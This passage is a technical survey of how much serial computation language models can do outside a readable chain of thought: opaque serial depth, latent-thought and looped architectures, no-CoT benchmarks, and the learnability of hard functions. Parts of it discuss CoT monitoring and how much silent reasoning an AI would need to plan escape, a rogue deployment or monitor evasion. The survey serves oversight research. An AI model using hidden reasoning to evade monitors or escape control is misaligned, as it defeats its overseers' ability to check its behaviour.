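The first two columns use the same weights, so the gain of 0.7 to 3.6 points comes from the feedback. With feedback on, the model also beats the standard transformer trained on the same text on all four tasks. But the extra passes meant that its pretraining used as much compute as ordinary training on 600 billion tokens, and none of the standard models in the comparison used the same amount. It is slightly ahead of the standard model trained on a trillion tokens in maths and behind it in coding. Many of these differences are small, and the standard error of a MATH-500 score is about two points because the test has only 500 problems.

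The model still writes out a chain of thought, so these results don't show that vectors can replace one. Before instruction tuning, its reasoning was often shorter with feedback on, but this effect weakened after tuning. Wang and colleagues suspect that the example solutions used for tuning, which came from ordinary token-by-token reasoning, taught the model to write everything out again.

### Does training make use of the recurrence?

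Feedback allows a long computation that never passes through readable text, and so could greatly increase opaque serial depth, as Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) note in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Wang and colleagues point out that feedback doesn't lengthen the longest possible computation, because written tokens already connect each forward pass to the next.

In principle, Wang and colleagues' model could carry out a long computation through its vectors alone, with the state at token 420 depending on a chain of 420 forward passes. One of their engineering tests suggests that it makes little use of this possibility. A saved conversation contains the tokens but not the vectors, so they tried to reconstruct the model's internal state with a few parallel passes over the text. On four MATH-500 solutions averaging 420 tokens, three passes recovered the stored keys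 and values to within about 1.2%, and the model's preferred next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Since so few passes were enough, the written tokens seem to carry nearly all of the long computation.

Four solutions are a small sample, and ordinary maths text may not require long hidden computations. The training may also be responsible, because three passes train the feedback over only two consecutive steps. This does little to teach the model to keep an intermediate result in its vectors for 50 steps without writing it down.

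A first check would be to train a standard transformer on 600 billion tokens and compare it with the full-bandwidth model. If the two performed equally well, the feedback would reduce the amount of training text needed but not the computation.

The theoretical advantage needs a different test, in which models can't use the text to do the computation. Researchers could train four models of the same size to track five cups. Three would be allowed only blank tokens between the moves and the answer. Of these, one would get padding alone, another would loop, and the third would feed back its last vector. The fourth model would write out the arrangements as usual. All four should get the same amount of training compute, with every extra pass counted. Because a loop is fast but uses a lot of arithmetic, researchers should compare the models twice at test time, once at equal waiting time and once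 at equal arithmetic.

The experiment would mainly measure how the longest solvable sequence grows with the number of latent steps. If that length doubled with every extra step or two, training would have found the parallel method that gives latent thought its theoretical advantage. If it grew only in proportion to the number of steps, each vector would be taking the place of one written arrangement. Replacing the vectors with a three-pass reconstruction should then ruin the model's accuracy on long sequences. If it didn't, or if the model with padding alone did just as well, the latent-thought model would not be using the recurrence for a long computation.

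## How much serial computation a model can do outside its chain of thought

Developers read a model's chain of thought (CoT) to check what the model is doing, which would be of little use if the model could do all its reasoning silently. There is an argument that on hard enough tasks it can't. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind, who credit the argument to Korbak and colleagues, make it precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It has three premises:

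1. Some tasks need a long series of steps, each of which depends on the one before.
2. One forward pass can carry out only a short series.
3. Only a written token can carry a result from the last layer back to the first.

If all three hold, a model that solves such a task has to write down some of its intermediate results, though not necessarily in a form that a reader would understand.

### Which tasks need many dependent steps

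Complexity theory supports the claim that such tasks exist, given some widely believed conjectures. One example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues is planning in a Markov decision process, where an agent chooses a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. An ordinary computer can solve this in polynomial time, but under those conjectures a circuit of logarithmic depth can't.

Results like this concern the worst case. A shallow circuit that must fail on some inputs might still succeed on 99.9% of them, and a model that did as well would hardly need its chain. He and colleagues therefore define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that constant-depth threshold circuits can reach on randomly drawn inputs. For the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, the ceiling is no better than guessing, or 1 in 60. (This has to assume that TC0 and NC1 differ, because the task is in NC1.)

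He and colleagues prove that replacing a model's chain with anything that ignores its content, such as filler tokens or a copy of the question, keeps the model's accuracy from exceeding the ceiling. Writing the replacement and producing the answer take only a constant number of passes, so a shallow circuit can simulate both. The theorem holds however the model was trained and whether or not the chain is readable.

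Nobody knows the maximum amount of serial computation a model can do outside its chain of thought on ordinary tasks, let alone on the tasks that worry safety researchers. Sheffield and colleagues argue that starting a rogue deployment inside an AI company, for example, seems to need a lot of serial reasoning, because the model would have to develop a strategy and revise it. This is plausible, but no theorem establishes it.

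### Measuring the depth of one forward pass

Counting layers is a crude way to measure how many serial steps a model can carry out in one pass, since it isn't obvious whether, for instance, a normalisation step counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth instead. They treat the generation of a whole text as one circuit, made of copies of the model joined by the tokens that pass between them. They mark some nodes as interpretable, normally the tokens of the input, the chain of thought and the output. For each interpretable node, they take the minimum depth of a circuit that computes it from the interpretable nodes before it. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these minimum depths.

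The circuits may use two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers by an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum. The other applies a function to a single number, and the function may consist of several pieces as long as each is analytic (roughly, very smooth). Adding k numbers in pairs takes ⌈log₂ k⌉ rounds. The number of gates can grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, because otherwise a giant lookup table could replace any network.

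The worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and sets the result to zero if it is negative.

- The first hidden layer takes one multiplication and one cut-off at zero, for a depth of 2.
- The second takes one multiplication, two rounds to add four products, and one cut-off, for a depth of 4.
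- The output takes one multiplication and two rounds of addition, for a depth of 3.

Counting the steps in the network as its designer wrote it gives a total of 9, which is a very loose upper bound on the depth. Once the weights are fixed, the network computes a piecewise linear function of a single number. The definition allows any such function as one gate, so the true depth is 1.

Finding the minimum depth of a large model is probably intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. The 1B model has 26 layers. Of these, 22 attend only to the last 512 tokens and each have a depth of 169. The other four attend to the whole context and each have a depth of 181 at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. The embedding, final normalisation and output add 48, so the total is 22 × 169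 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490. The 27B model has 62 layers and a total depth of 11,662.

Most of this depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. For example, summing the 1,152 entries of a vector takes 11 rounds. A depth of 4,490 therefore doesn't mean 4,490 steps of reasoning, and there is no known way to convert depth into reasoning steps.

The number of steps a model can do at a given depth also depends on the task. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates that frontier models probably have around 100 layers. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 97 layers are enough to track five cups through 8.4 million moves, because the moves can be combined in pairs. If the steps of a task can't be regrouped and each takes at least one layer, the same model can do fewer than 100 steps. It is therefore reasonable to claim that one pass supplies little serial computation for tasks whose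 steps can't be regrouped, but not for every task that in theory needs more layers as it gets longer.

### Other ways back to the first layer

The architecture determines whether computation can return to the first layer without going through a written token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give upper bounds, ignoring constant factors, on the serial computation that several designs can do outside the chain of thought. In these bounds, L is the number of layers, D the length of the vectors, T the number of tokens, and C the number of latent thoughts.

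| Architecture | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer with latent thought | L·C(log T + log D) |
| Model with unreadable memory kept between queries | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

In a standard transformer, an opaque path ends at the next token, so it can pass through the layers only once. A recurrent network also passes a state from each token to the next, which can lengthen the path by as many as T steps. With latent thought, each thought adds a full forward pass to the path. If Gemma 3 1B fed back its last vector 1,000 times, the bound on its serial computation would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million.

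The bound for recurrent models can also be loose. Mamba, a recurrent architecture, normally updates its state one token at a time, but a circuit can compute the same updates in parallel, so Sheffield and colleagues rate its depth as only moderately higher than a transformer's.

A looped transformer runs its layers k times before each token, which multiplies its serial depth by k if each loop stores its own keys and values. If the loops share them instead, the first loop at one token can read what the last loop computed at an earlier token, so the depth grows with the length of the text.

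### Deciding in advance what counts as readable

All these figures depend on which nodes count as interpretable. If an evaluator decided that latent thoughts were readable, the bound for latent thought would fall to that of a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests. The first, which requires a finished model, is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node alone. The second is whether training mainly pushed the node to resemble human-written text. This takes judgement, because reinforcement learning also rewards a chain of thought for being useful, whether or not anyone can read it.

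Sheffield and colleagues' version, which first appeared on Redwood Research's blog in September 2026, sets the rules before training begins. A node counts as an interpretable bottleneck if it meets three conditions:

- The model learned to produce its outputs by imitating material people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Nobody has since added outputs without such a meaning.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data.

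Sheffield and colleagues add that training must not send gradients back through the token. A developer can check all of these conditions from the architecture and the training plan. The abstract tokens of Ramji and colleagues fail the second condition, so a string of 128 such tokens multiplies the depth by about 128. However, an ordinary chain of thought still counts as interpretable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this drawback so that developers can use the measure when deciding which models to train.

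Their gates are also more powerful. Each can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so it can do several multiplications and additions at once. This more than halves the bound for Gemma 3 1B, as the table shows. The automated count comes from a program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released. The program runs in seconds but misses some shortcuts.

| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
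| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, automated | 5,728 | 14,856 |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, by hand | 4,490 | 11,662 |
| Sheffield and colleagues, by hand | 1,954 | Not given |

The model in the middle column is the same throughout, so a depth figure means little unless the counting rules are stated. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers of secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, counting both the same way.

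Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, probably have lower depth than ordinary models, but much of the difference in their example may come from the layer count. Their mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and a depth of 4,096, while Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers and a depth of 11,268. They also evaluated the mixture-of-experts model on 512 tokens rather than 128,000.

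A high count can also reflect trivial work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, repeatedly normalises a set of 16 numbers in every layer. This adds about 12,200 to its depth, although the operation has no learned parameters and can't plausibly hide reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. Even so, they find no open-weight model with a written chain of thought whose depth exceeds 17,000, and they project that depth will double only every three to four years if developers keep scaling standard transformers.

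### OpenAI's factor of two

OpenAI hasn't published a depth for its models. The closest thing is a statement by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted by Sheffield and colleagues, that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's present frontier models, including its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In early September 2026, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Kahn (2026) describes the reaction in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*. Pachocki replied on X that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought and would share more about the architecture later.

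Outsiders can't check this claim because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture, and the quoted sentence doesn't define how depth is counted. If depth includes everything computed between one readable token and the next, the claim rules out latent thought that continues from token to token, which would multiply the depth by hundreds or thousands. It is still compatible with looping, since running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as running 120 ordinary layers once.

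The choice of GPT-4 as the baseline also matters, because Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They project that ordinary scaling would take three to four years to double depth.

As Raschka points out, reusing layers doesn't by itself stop a looped model from writing out a chain of thought. It adds hidden computation before each token, just as extra ordinary layers would. Kahn's statement that the only text a looped model produces is its final answer is therefore wrong as a general description.

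### What models solve without a chain

Depth limits what a model could do silently. To find out what it actually does, researchers ask for an answer with no written reasoning.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared three open-weight models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with and without written reasoning. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two maths benchmarks. The largest model went from 39.9% to 93.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On two multiple-choice tests that depend mostly on knowledge, the gain was at most 4.6 points.

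This contrast fits the necessity argument, but the study can't show that serial depth causes it. The direct answers to the maths problems could be up to 32 or 64 tokens long, which allows up to 32 or 64 forward passes. Kurtulush also labels the maths benchmarks P-complete, although GSM8K problems take only two to eight steps and P-completeness concerns problems of growing size. When a separate language model checked which kind of computation each problem involved, its agreement with the study's labels was 0.29, against a target of 0.7 and a maximum of 1. Kurtulush calculates that the theorem behind the study, by Chen and colleagues, would first apply to the smallest model at about 10^(10^34) tokens.

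He and colleagues have the better design, because they also test a task with a known ceiling. When they gave open-weight reasoning models the five-object problem in words and erased the chain of thought, accuracy fell to the guessing baseline. On two sets of competition maths problems, where the ceiling is unknown, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 points. These drops may overstate how much the models need the chain, because their developers trained them to answer after reasoning. The models might do better if they were trained to answer directly.

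Ryan Greenblatt's series for Redwood Research includes the estimate above that Claude Opus 4.5, without a chain of thought, can solve half of the maths problems that take a person 3.5 minutes. This time is called the model's 50% time horizon. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports a broader test on 37 benchmarks, 31 of which require a single-token answer. The researchers confirmed that Astra used no hidden reasoning tokens in their filler-token runs. The table gives some of the scores as percentages.

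| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (arithmetic puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with a median gain of 12 points. Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without a chain of thought* likewise finds Astra much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at questions that require several linked inferences.

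Turning such scores into a time horizon is much harder. GPT-5.5's horizon on this suite was 3.0 minutes. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so its fitted curve barely falls as tasks get longer. That curve gives a horizon of 2.5 hours with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour.

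One commenter objected that the upper end of this interval comes almost entirely from the assumption, and that Astra might well solve half of real tasks that take 2 to 4 hours. But for the 16 benchmarks that allow a separate estimate, the median horizon is only two to three minutes. The raw scores are good evidence that Astra can do more than GPT-5.5 without a chain of thought, but none of these horizon estimates is very reliable.

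Elicitation is a further problem. Sheffield and colleagues note that a model may not use its full ability when told to answer at once, so results from a simple prompt can understate what it can do. Extensive fine-tuning can overstate the model's original ability by teaching it something new.

### Why human time is a poor measure of depth

Even a reliable time horizon would not measure serial depth. A person might need half an hour to add up 1,000 numbers, while a circuit can do it in ten rounds of pairwise addition. Astra's perfect score on chains of up to ten lookups may not reflect ten serial steps either. If the prompt contains all the links, a model could double the number of links it has followed at each layer, as in k-hop induction, where Sanford and colleagues' construction follows ten hops in five layers. Questions whose links the model must recall from memory would be a better test,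 because it can't easily look up the later links before it has found the earlier ones.

Filler tokens provide more direct evidence that depth isn't the only limit. Adding 500 counting tokens to the prompt raised Astra's score in competition maths by 12.4 points. Filler lets a model do more computation in parallel but adds almost no depth, so Astra already had enough depth to solve at least some of the problems it had failed.

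*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". How worrying this is depends partly on how much silent reasoning a harmful plan takes. Commenters on the time-horizon estimate disagreed about how much is needed. One thought four minutes was more than enough to consider escaping and look for harmless-seeming ways to begin. Another thought even 15 to 60 minutes was too little for long-term planning or for evading good monitors, if the AI company was competent.

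### Connecting the bound to performance

A low upper bound on depth guarantees that the model can't carry out any silent computation that needs more depth. A high upper bound is much less informative because the same function might have a far shallower circuit, as in the network that had a bound of 9 but needed a depth of only 1. A trained model may also leave much of its depth unused. Researchers have removed or reordered the middle layers of some trained models with little harm, which suggests that those layers did not form one long chain of dependent steps.

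In small models, depth predicts performance. Merrill and Sabharwal found that every 4.8 extra layers doubled the number of rearrangements a model could track. There is no comparable result for frontier models. The competition maths score nearly doubled between GPT-5.5 and Astra, but public information doesn't show whether Astra is deeper or makes better use of the same depth.

Looped transformers would allow a cleaner experiment, because a researcher can change their depth without changing their weights. The researcher would train the models with varying numbers of loops, so that training covers every loop count used in the test, and then have them answer without a chain of thought. One task could be tracking five cups, where a model can take a shortcut by combining steps in pairs. The other could be Chen and colleagues' series of lookups, where placing the keys at the end of the prompt prevents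 this shortcut. The model would have to answer immediately after the keys, because padding there could restore the shortcut.

If models use their depth fully, a fixed number of extra loops should double the number of cup moves they can track, but increase the number of lookups they can do by only a fixed amount. If extra loops made no difference, the limit would come from what the model learned in training, and a bound on depth would be little help in predicting its performance.

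Developers could run the lookup task on their frontier models and publish the longest series of lookups each one solves, along with its depth as a multiple of Gemma 3's. If deeper models solved longer series, a developer could use depth to predict a model's silent reasoning before training it. If the longest series differed by a factor of ten between models of equal depth, depth would still set a limit, but developers would have to test each model directly to learn how close it comes to that limit.

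## Which solutions training finds, and whether they hold on longer inputs

A model's depth limits what it can compute with any setting of its weights, but training still has to find a suitable setting from a limited number of examples. Even if it does, the model may fail on inputs longer than those it trained on. For example, transformers can express PARITY, and training sometimes finds a solution for short strings of one fixed length. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, by Hahn and Rofin, reports 39 successful runs at 25 bits. But solutions learned on short strings usually fail on longer ones.

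### How often one flip changes the answer

The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function at a bit string is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the answer. Its average sensitivity at length n is the mean over all 2^n strings. Every flip changes the answer to PARITY, so its average sensitivity is n, the highest possible. A function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1.

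For MAJORITY, only strings close to a tie contribute to the average sensitivity. With three bits, 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0, because no single flip changes the majority. Each of the other six strings has sensitivity 2 (in 110, flipping either 1 changes the answer), so the average is 6 × 2/8 = 1.5. At larger odd lengths, the strings where one flip can change the answer make up about 1.6/√n of the total, and each has about n/2 sensitive positions, so the average is about 0.8√n. At 101 bits, the average sensitivity is about 8 for MAJORITY and 101 for PARITY.

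Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that any function a one-layer transformer computes has an average sensitivity of at most √n times a power of log n. This limit is not much higher than the average sensitivity of MAJORITY, and it implies that one layer cannot compute PARITY. Deeper transformers can exceed the limit, but only with finely balanced weights.

### Sensitive functions and sharp minima

Changing one bit of an input of length n moves the vectors at the other positions by only O(1/n), but a model that computes PARITY must flip its answer in response. Layer normalisation can amplify this small change, since it turns (0.0001, −0.0001) into (1, −1) and (−0.0001, 0.0001) into (−1, 1).

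Now suppose a small change in the weights adds 0.01 to the first entry. The vectors become (0.0101, −0.0001) and (0.0099, 0.0001), and layer normalisation turns both into (1, −1), so the difference between them is lost. On longer inputs the original difference is smaller, so an even smaller change in the weights is enough to remove it.

Hahn and Rofin prove that this fragility is unavoidable for transformers without causal masking. They define the blow-up as the largest factor by which layer normalisation magnifies any vector in a layer, multiplied over all layers, and show that

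C · (average squared blow-up) ≥ as(f) / √(n log n) − H/n

Here as(f) is the average sensitivity, H is the number of heads, and C depends on the size of the weights. For PARITY, the first term on the right is about 33 at 10,000 bits and 269 at a million, so either the weights or the blow-up must keep growing. For MAJORITY, the same term stays below 1.

The second step bounds sharpness, the mean squared change in the output when the weights move a small distance in a random direction. For a function with outputs +1 and −1, sharpness is at least as(f)/n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the length of the model's vectors. This holds for any distance, however small, if the inputs are long enough. For PARITY the bound is nearly 1, which is the error of a model that always outputs 0. For MAJORITY it is about 0.8/√n, which tends to zero.

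Gradient descent is unlikely to reach such an isolated solution. The result also explains the failures on longer inputs, because even if training comes very close to weights that work at every length, the remaining deviation makes the answers wrong once the input is long enough. Amiri and colleagues find that multiplication, computing a median and deciding whether a graph contains a given path also have average sensitivity proportional to n, so the same obstacle applies to them.

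In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, sharpness for PARITY rose steadily as the input length increased from 4 to 30 bits. For MAJORITY, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. At 25 bits, the loss on PARITY fell suddenly just as sharpness shot up. These runs show that training can still find a sharp minimum on short inputs. The theorem describes the loss landscape but not the path training takes through it, and it doesn't give the input length at which training can no longer reach such a minimum.

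Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, count the strings at which a function's sensitivity is zero. Let D be the length of the vectors and L the number of layers. If a function has fewer than n^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) such strings of length n, for large n, the weights that compute it have zero volume in the space of all weights, so a random starting point almost surely misses them. PARITY has no such strings, but neither does the function that returns the first bit, which transformers learn easily in practice.

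With D = 4,096 and L = 32, the threshold is about n^59. This exceeds the total number of strings for n below about 535, so the result can't apply to inputs that short. Kövér and colleagues call these functions unlearnable, but training moves away from its random starting point, so zero volume alone doesn't prove that training can't find them. Their result also assumes that the small constant inside layer normalisation is zero.

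Sharpness might also determine which of several solutions a model learns. Barcelo and colleagues propose randomly perturbing the weights of deep and shallow constructions that simulate the same finite automaton and comparing the losses. If trained models used the flattest solution for each automaton, sharpness would predict their mechanism as well as the difficulty of the task.

### How much of the input carries a signal

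*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains the difficulty through the data instead of the weights. In its cycle task, a graph is either one cycle of 2n vertices or two separate cycles of n vertices. The model reads the list of edges and must decide whether two given vertices are connected. In the single cycle, these vertices are n steps apart. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so a model that considers fewer than n edges can only guess.

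The globality of a task is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the count of each token in the input, give at least 1/n^c bits of information about the answer, for some constant c. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer with random initial weights can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if globality stays constant as n grows. They prove that gradient descent fails on a variant with one cycle or three, under technical assumptions such as limited numerical precision or noise in the gradients. In their experiments on the original task, a model with 10 million parameters learned nothing in 100,000 training steps at n = 7, a graph of 14 vertices.

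Globality also helps to explain shortcuts. On random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 edges, a transformer answered the same question with about 80% accuracy, almost entirely by checking whether the first vertex had any outgoing edges and the second any incoming ones. A rule that checks only this scores about 82%. On graphs made of separate cycles, where the rule is useless, the model's accuracy fell to 50%, even for vertices two steps apart.

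### Where the two accounts disagree

Sensitivity and globality give opposite predictions for two versions of parity, ordinary PARITY and the parity of √n particular bits that the learner has to identify.

| Task | Average sensitivity | Tokens needed besides the counts | Obstacle from sensitivity? | Obstacle from globality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY of all n bits | n | 0 | Yes | No |
| Parity of √n hidden bits | √n | √n | No | Yes |
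| MAJORITY | About 0.8√n | 0 | No | No |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | No | No |

The globality account has strong support in the case of hidden bits. Any √n − 1 of these bits are independent of the answer, and Abbe and colleagues cite a proof that neural networks of polynomial size can't learn such parities in polynomial time under standard training assumptions.

Under the globality conjecture, some transformer should be able to learn ordinary PARITY. If the model mostly ignores positions, its first layer averages the bits, and the model could memorise the right answer for each of the n + 1 possible averages. Trained transformers struggle with PARITY, so the evidence so far favours the sensitivity account. But the two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because the globality conjecture lets the model grow with n and requires only slightly better accuracy than guessing, whereas the sharpness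 theorem holds the model's size fixed while n grows.

Researchers could test the prediction directly by training transformers on PARITY with positional encodings close to zero and vectors that get longer with n. If the compute needed for training grew only polynomially, globality would be the better guide to what large enough models can learn. If it grew exponentially, the conjecture would need to account for sharpness.

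### One hard function as a sequence of easy ones

Written intermediate steps remove both obstacles if the training data includes them. When the steps are running parities, the model reads the correct earlier digits during training, so each new digit depends only on the previous digit and one input bit. Flipping either one changes the new digit. For a 1,000-bit input, the model therefore learns 1,000 predictions with sensitivity 2 instead of one with sensitivity 1,000. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded for every finite automaton. They also found that sharpness stayed low on strings of around 300 bits.

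The globality of each step is also 2. Suppose the answer depends on 20 hidden bits out of 100. Without intermediate steps, a learner that tried every possible set of 20 bits would have to search about 5 × 10^20 sets, and finding a partly correct set would not help it narrow the search. With running parities over the hidden bits as intermediate steps, it can find the bits one at a time, testing at most 100 candidates for each.

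But a model can learn every step and still stop after the wrong number of them. Abbe and colleagues trained a model to solve the cycle task by writing out its path around the graph. It learned paths of length 6 perfectly but failed on paths of length 12, although the graphs were no larger. They then changed the attention mask so that each step could attend only to the question and the previous step, and renumbered the positions so that every step looked like the first. With this "inductive scratchpad", the model solved the longer paths. On parity, models trained on up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55 bits, but this also required random spaces between the input bits.

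### How many examples a written chain needs

If the same rule produces every token of a chain, the number of examples needed to learn it doesn't have to grow with the length of the chain. Suppose a learner chooses from a finite list of N rules and picks any rule that reproduces m example chains in full. A rule that gets the chain wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs passes this test with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Adding this up over all N rules shows that the learner avoids every such rule with probability at least 1 − δ if

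m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For the parity of a hidden set of bits out of 100, there are 2^100 possible rules, so about 7,400 examples are enough for an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence. The number of written steps doesn't appear in the formula. Rules with real-valued weights need a measure of complexity other than ln N. More generally, Joshi and colleagues proved in 2025 that if one fixed rule generates every token, the number of examples needed can depend on the complexity of a single step and not on the length of the chain. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) explain this result in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*.

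The calculation for a finite list also works if the learner sees only final answers, so for hidden parities the examples contain enough information even without the intermediate steps. The difficulty is finding the right rule, and counting examples doesn't show whether gradient descent can find it.

### A guarantee for gradient descent

Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that gradient descent can find the rule in one setting. They train a single transformer layer without positional encodings on short problems in which each line applies an action to the value of an earlier variable. The training data contains the correct value at every step, and the model learns to write these values. How far it generalises depends on the kind of action.

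- If exactly one action takes any given value to any other, as with turns of a six-position dial, training on problems of constant length is enough for problems of length d^c. Here d is the greatest length the setting allows and c is a constant between 0 and 1.
- If many actions do so, the model generalises only to a constant multiple of the training length. This happens when the actions are rearrangements of five cups and the model follows one cup, because 24 of the 120 rearrangements move a cup from place 2 to place 4.

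They attribute the difference to how sharply attention focuses on the relevant lines. In softmax attention, many irrelevant lines can together outweigh a relevant one even if each has a low score. If the relevant line's score is 7 higher than each irrelevant line's, it gets 99% of the weight among 10 irrelevant lines but only 52% among 1,000.

For the cup problem, they prove that after the model trains on its own solutions to problems of length 2^k, it can solve problems of length 2^(k+1). Starting from four steps, ten rounds would reach 4,096 steps. Following a cup is NC1-complete, and they believe theirs is the first proof that gradient descent can teach a transformer such a problem.

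The guarantee covers one layer and one artificial text format. It also relies on correct steps for the short problems, so it doesn't explain how a model would learn the method without them.

### When nobody supplies the steps

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers without specifying the steps. Abbe and colleagues study a similar setup, in which a transformer with random initial weights can write intermediate tokens, but its loss depends only on the final answer, averaged over every chain it might write. Gradient descent still fails on their variant of the cycle task. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning estimates the same kind of average from samples, so it may also fail when a model must learn to reason from scratch by reward alone.

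Language models don't start from scratch, however, because their pretraining text contains many worked solutions. How much this helps depends on the length of the problem. Suppose a model already tries to write running parities but makes an independent error in each step with probability q. Two errors cancel out, so its final answer is correct with probability

(1 + (1 − 2q)^n) / 2

With q = 0.1, the model's accuracy is 55% on 10 bits, which takes a few hundred attempts to tell apart from guessing. On 100 bits, accuracy exceeds 50% by only about 10^−10, which would take around 10^20 attempts to detect. But if the model first reduces q to 0.01 by practising on short strings, its accuracy on 100 bits rises to 57%, and the reward becomes informative again.

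This simple model suggests that the order of the training problems matters a lot. In an experiment on the supervised cycle task, Abbe and colleagues found that mixing in smaller graphs let the model start learning n = 7 within 30,000 steps. The training in the self-training theorem also moves from short problems to long ones, but it begins with supplied steps and uses no reward.

A theory of reinforcement learning for reasoning would have to start with a pretrained model that writes a correct next step with a given probability. A useful theorem would give the number of rewarded attempts the model needs as a function of that probability and the number of steps. It should also cover models that haven't yet learned what kind of step to write; the calculation above assumes they have.

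### An idealised learner that generalises to longer inputs

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the leading account of length generalisation in models that answer without a chain of thought. It studies an idealised learner that chooses a transformer for each maximum length n. The learner considers all transformers that give the right output on every input of length up to n/2, and picks one with nearly the lowest complexity penalty. The penalty rises with the number of layers, heads and bits of precision, with the size of the weights, and with attention between distant positions that depends only on their locations.

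They prove that this learner eventually succeeds on all lengths up to n, with a bounded penalty, exactly when a single algorithm of a certain kind solves the task at every length. The algorithm can use positions in two ways. It can use a repeating pattern, such as odd and even positions, and it can give special treatment to positions within a fixed distance, such as the one just before. The bounded penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so the learner has rejected all of them once the training inputs are long enough.

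Programs in C-RASP, the language based on counting earlier positions, compile into algorithms of this kind. So do programs in an extended version that can use positions in the two ways just described. For example, the extended version can check for two b's in a row, which plain C-RASP can't:

prev(i) := #[j ≤ i, j = i − 1 : b(j)]

pair(i) := b(i) and prev(i) ≥ 1

The learner is therefore guaranteed to generalise on any task with such a program.

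| Task | Extended C-RASP program? |
|---|---|
| MAJORITY | Yes, without using positions |
| Even-length strings of a's | Yes, using a repeating pattern |
| PARITY | No |
| Is the last symbol other than e a b? | No |
| Copying an arbitrary string | No |
| Adding two n-digit numbers | No |

A communication argument rules out copying when symbols can repeat. If Alice holds the first half of the input and Bob the second, Bob can simulate any algorithm of the permitted kind on his half after receiving a message of order log n bits, but he would need the whole first half to copy it. The argument works for any fixed number of layers because the algorithm can use positions in only a few ways. If no symbol repeats, an induction head can find the next symbol to copy, and the guarantee applies.

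### From the idealised learner to real training

Huang, Yang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols, used lengths 51 to 100 to choose training settings, and tested the models on lengths 101 to 150. The tasks were eight algorithmic problems and 17 regular languages. They found extended C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The models generalised only on the 13 languages with programs, and the algorithmic problems followed the same pattern. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) still describes the C-RASP framework as the most predictive account its authors know of, though with several remaining problems. One exception is k-hop induction, on which small transformers trained by Altabaa and colleagues generalise although C-RASP classes the task as hard.

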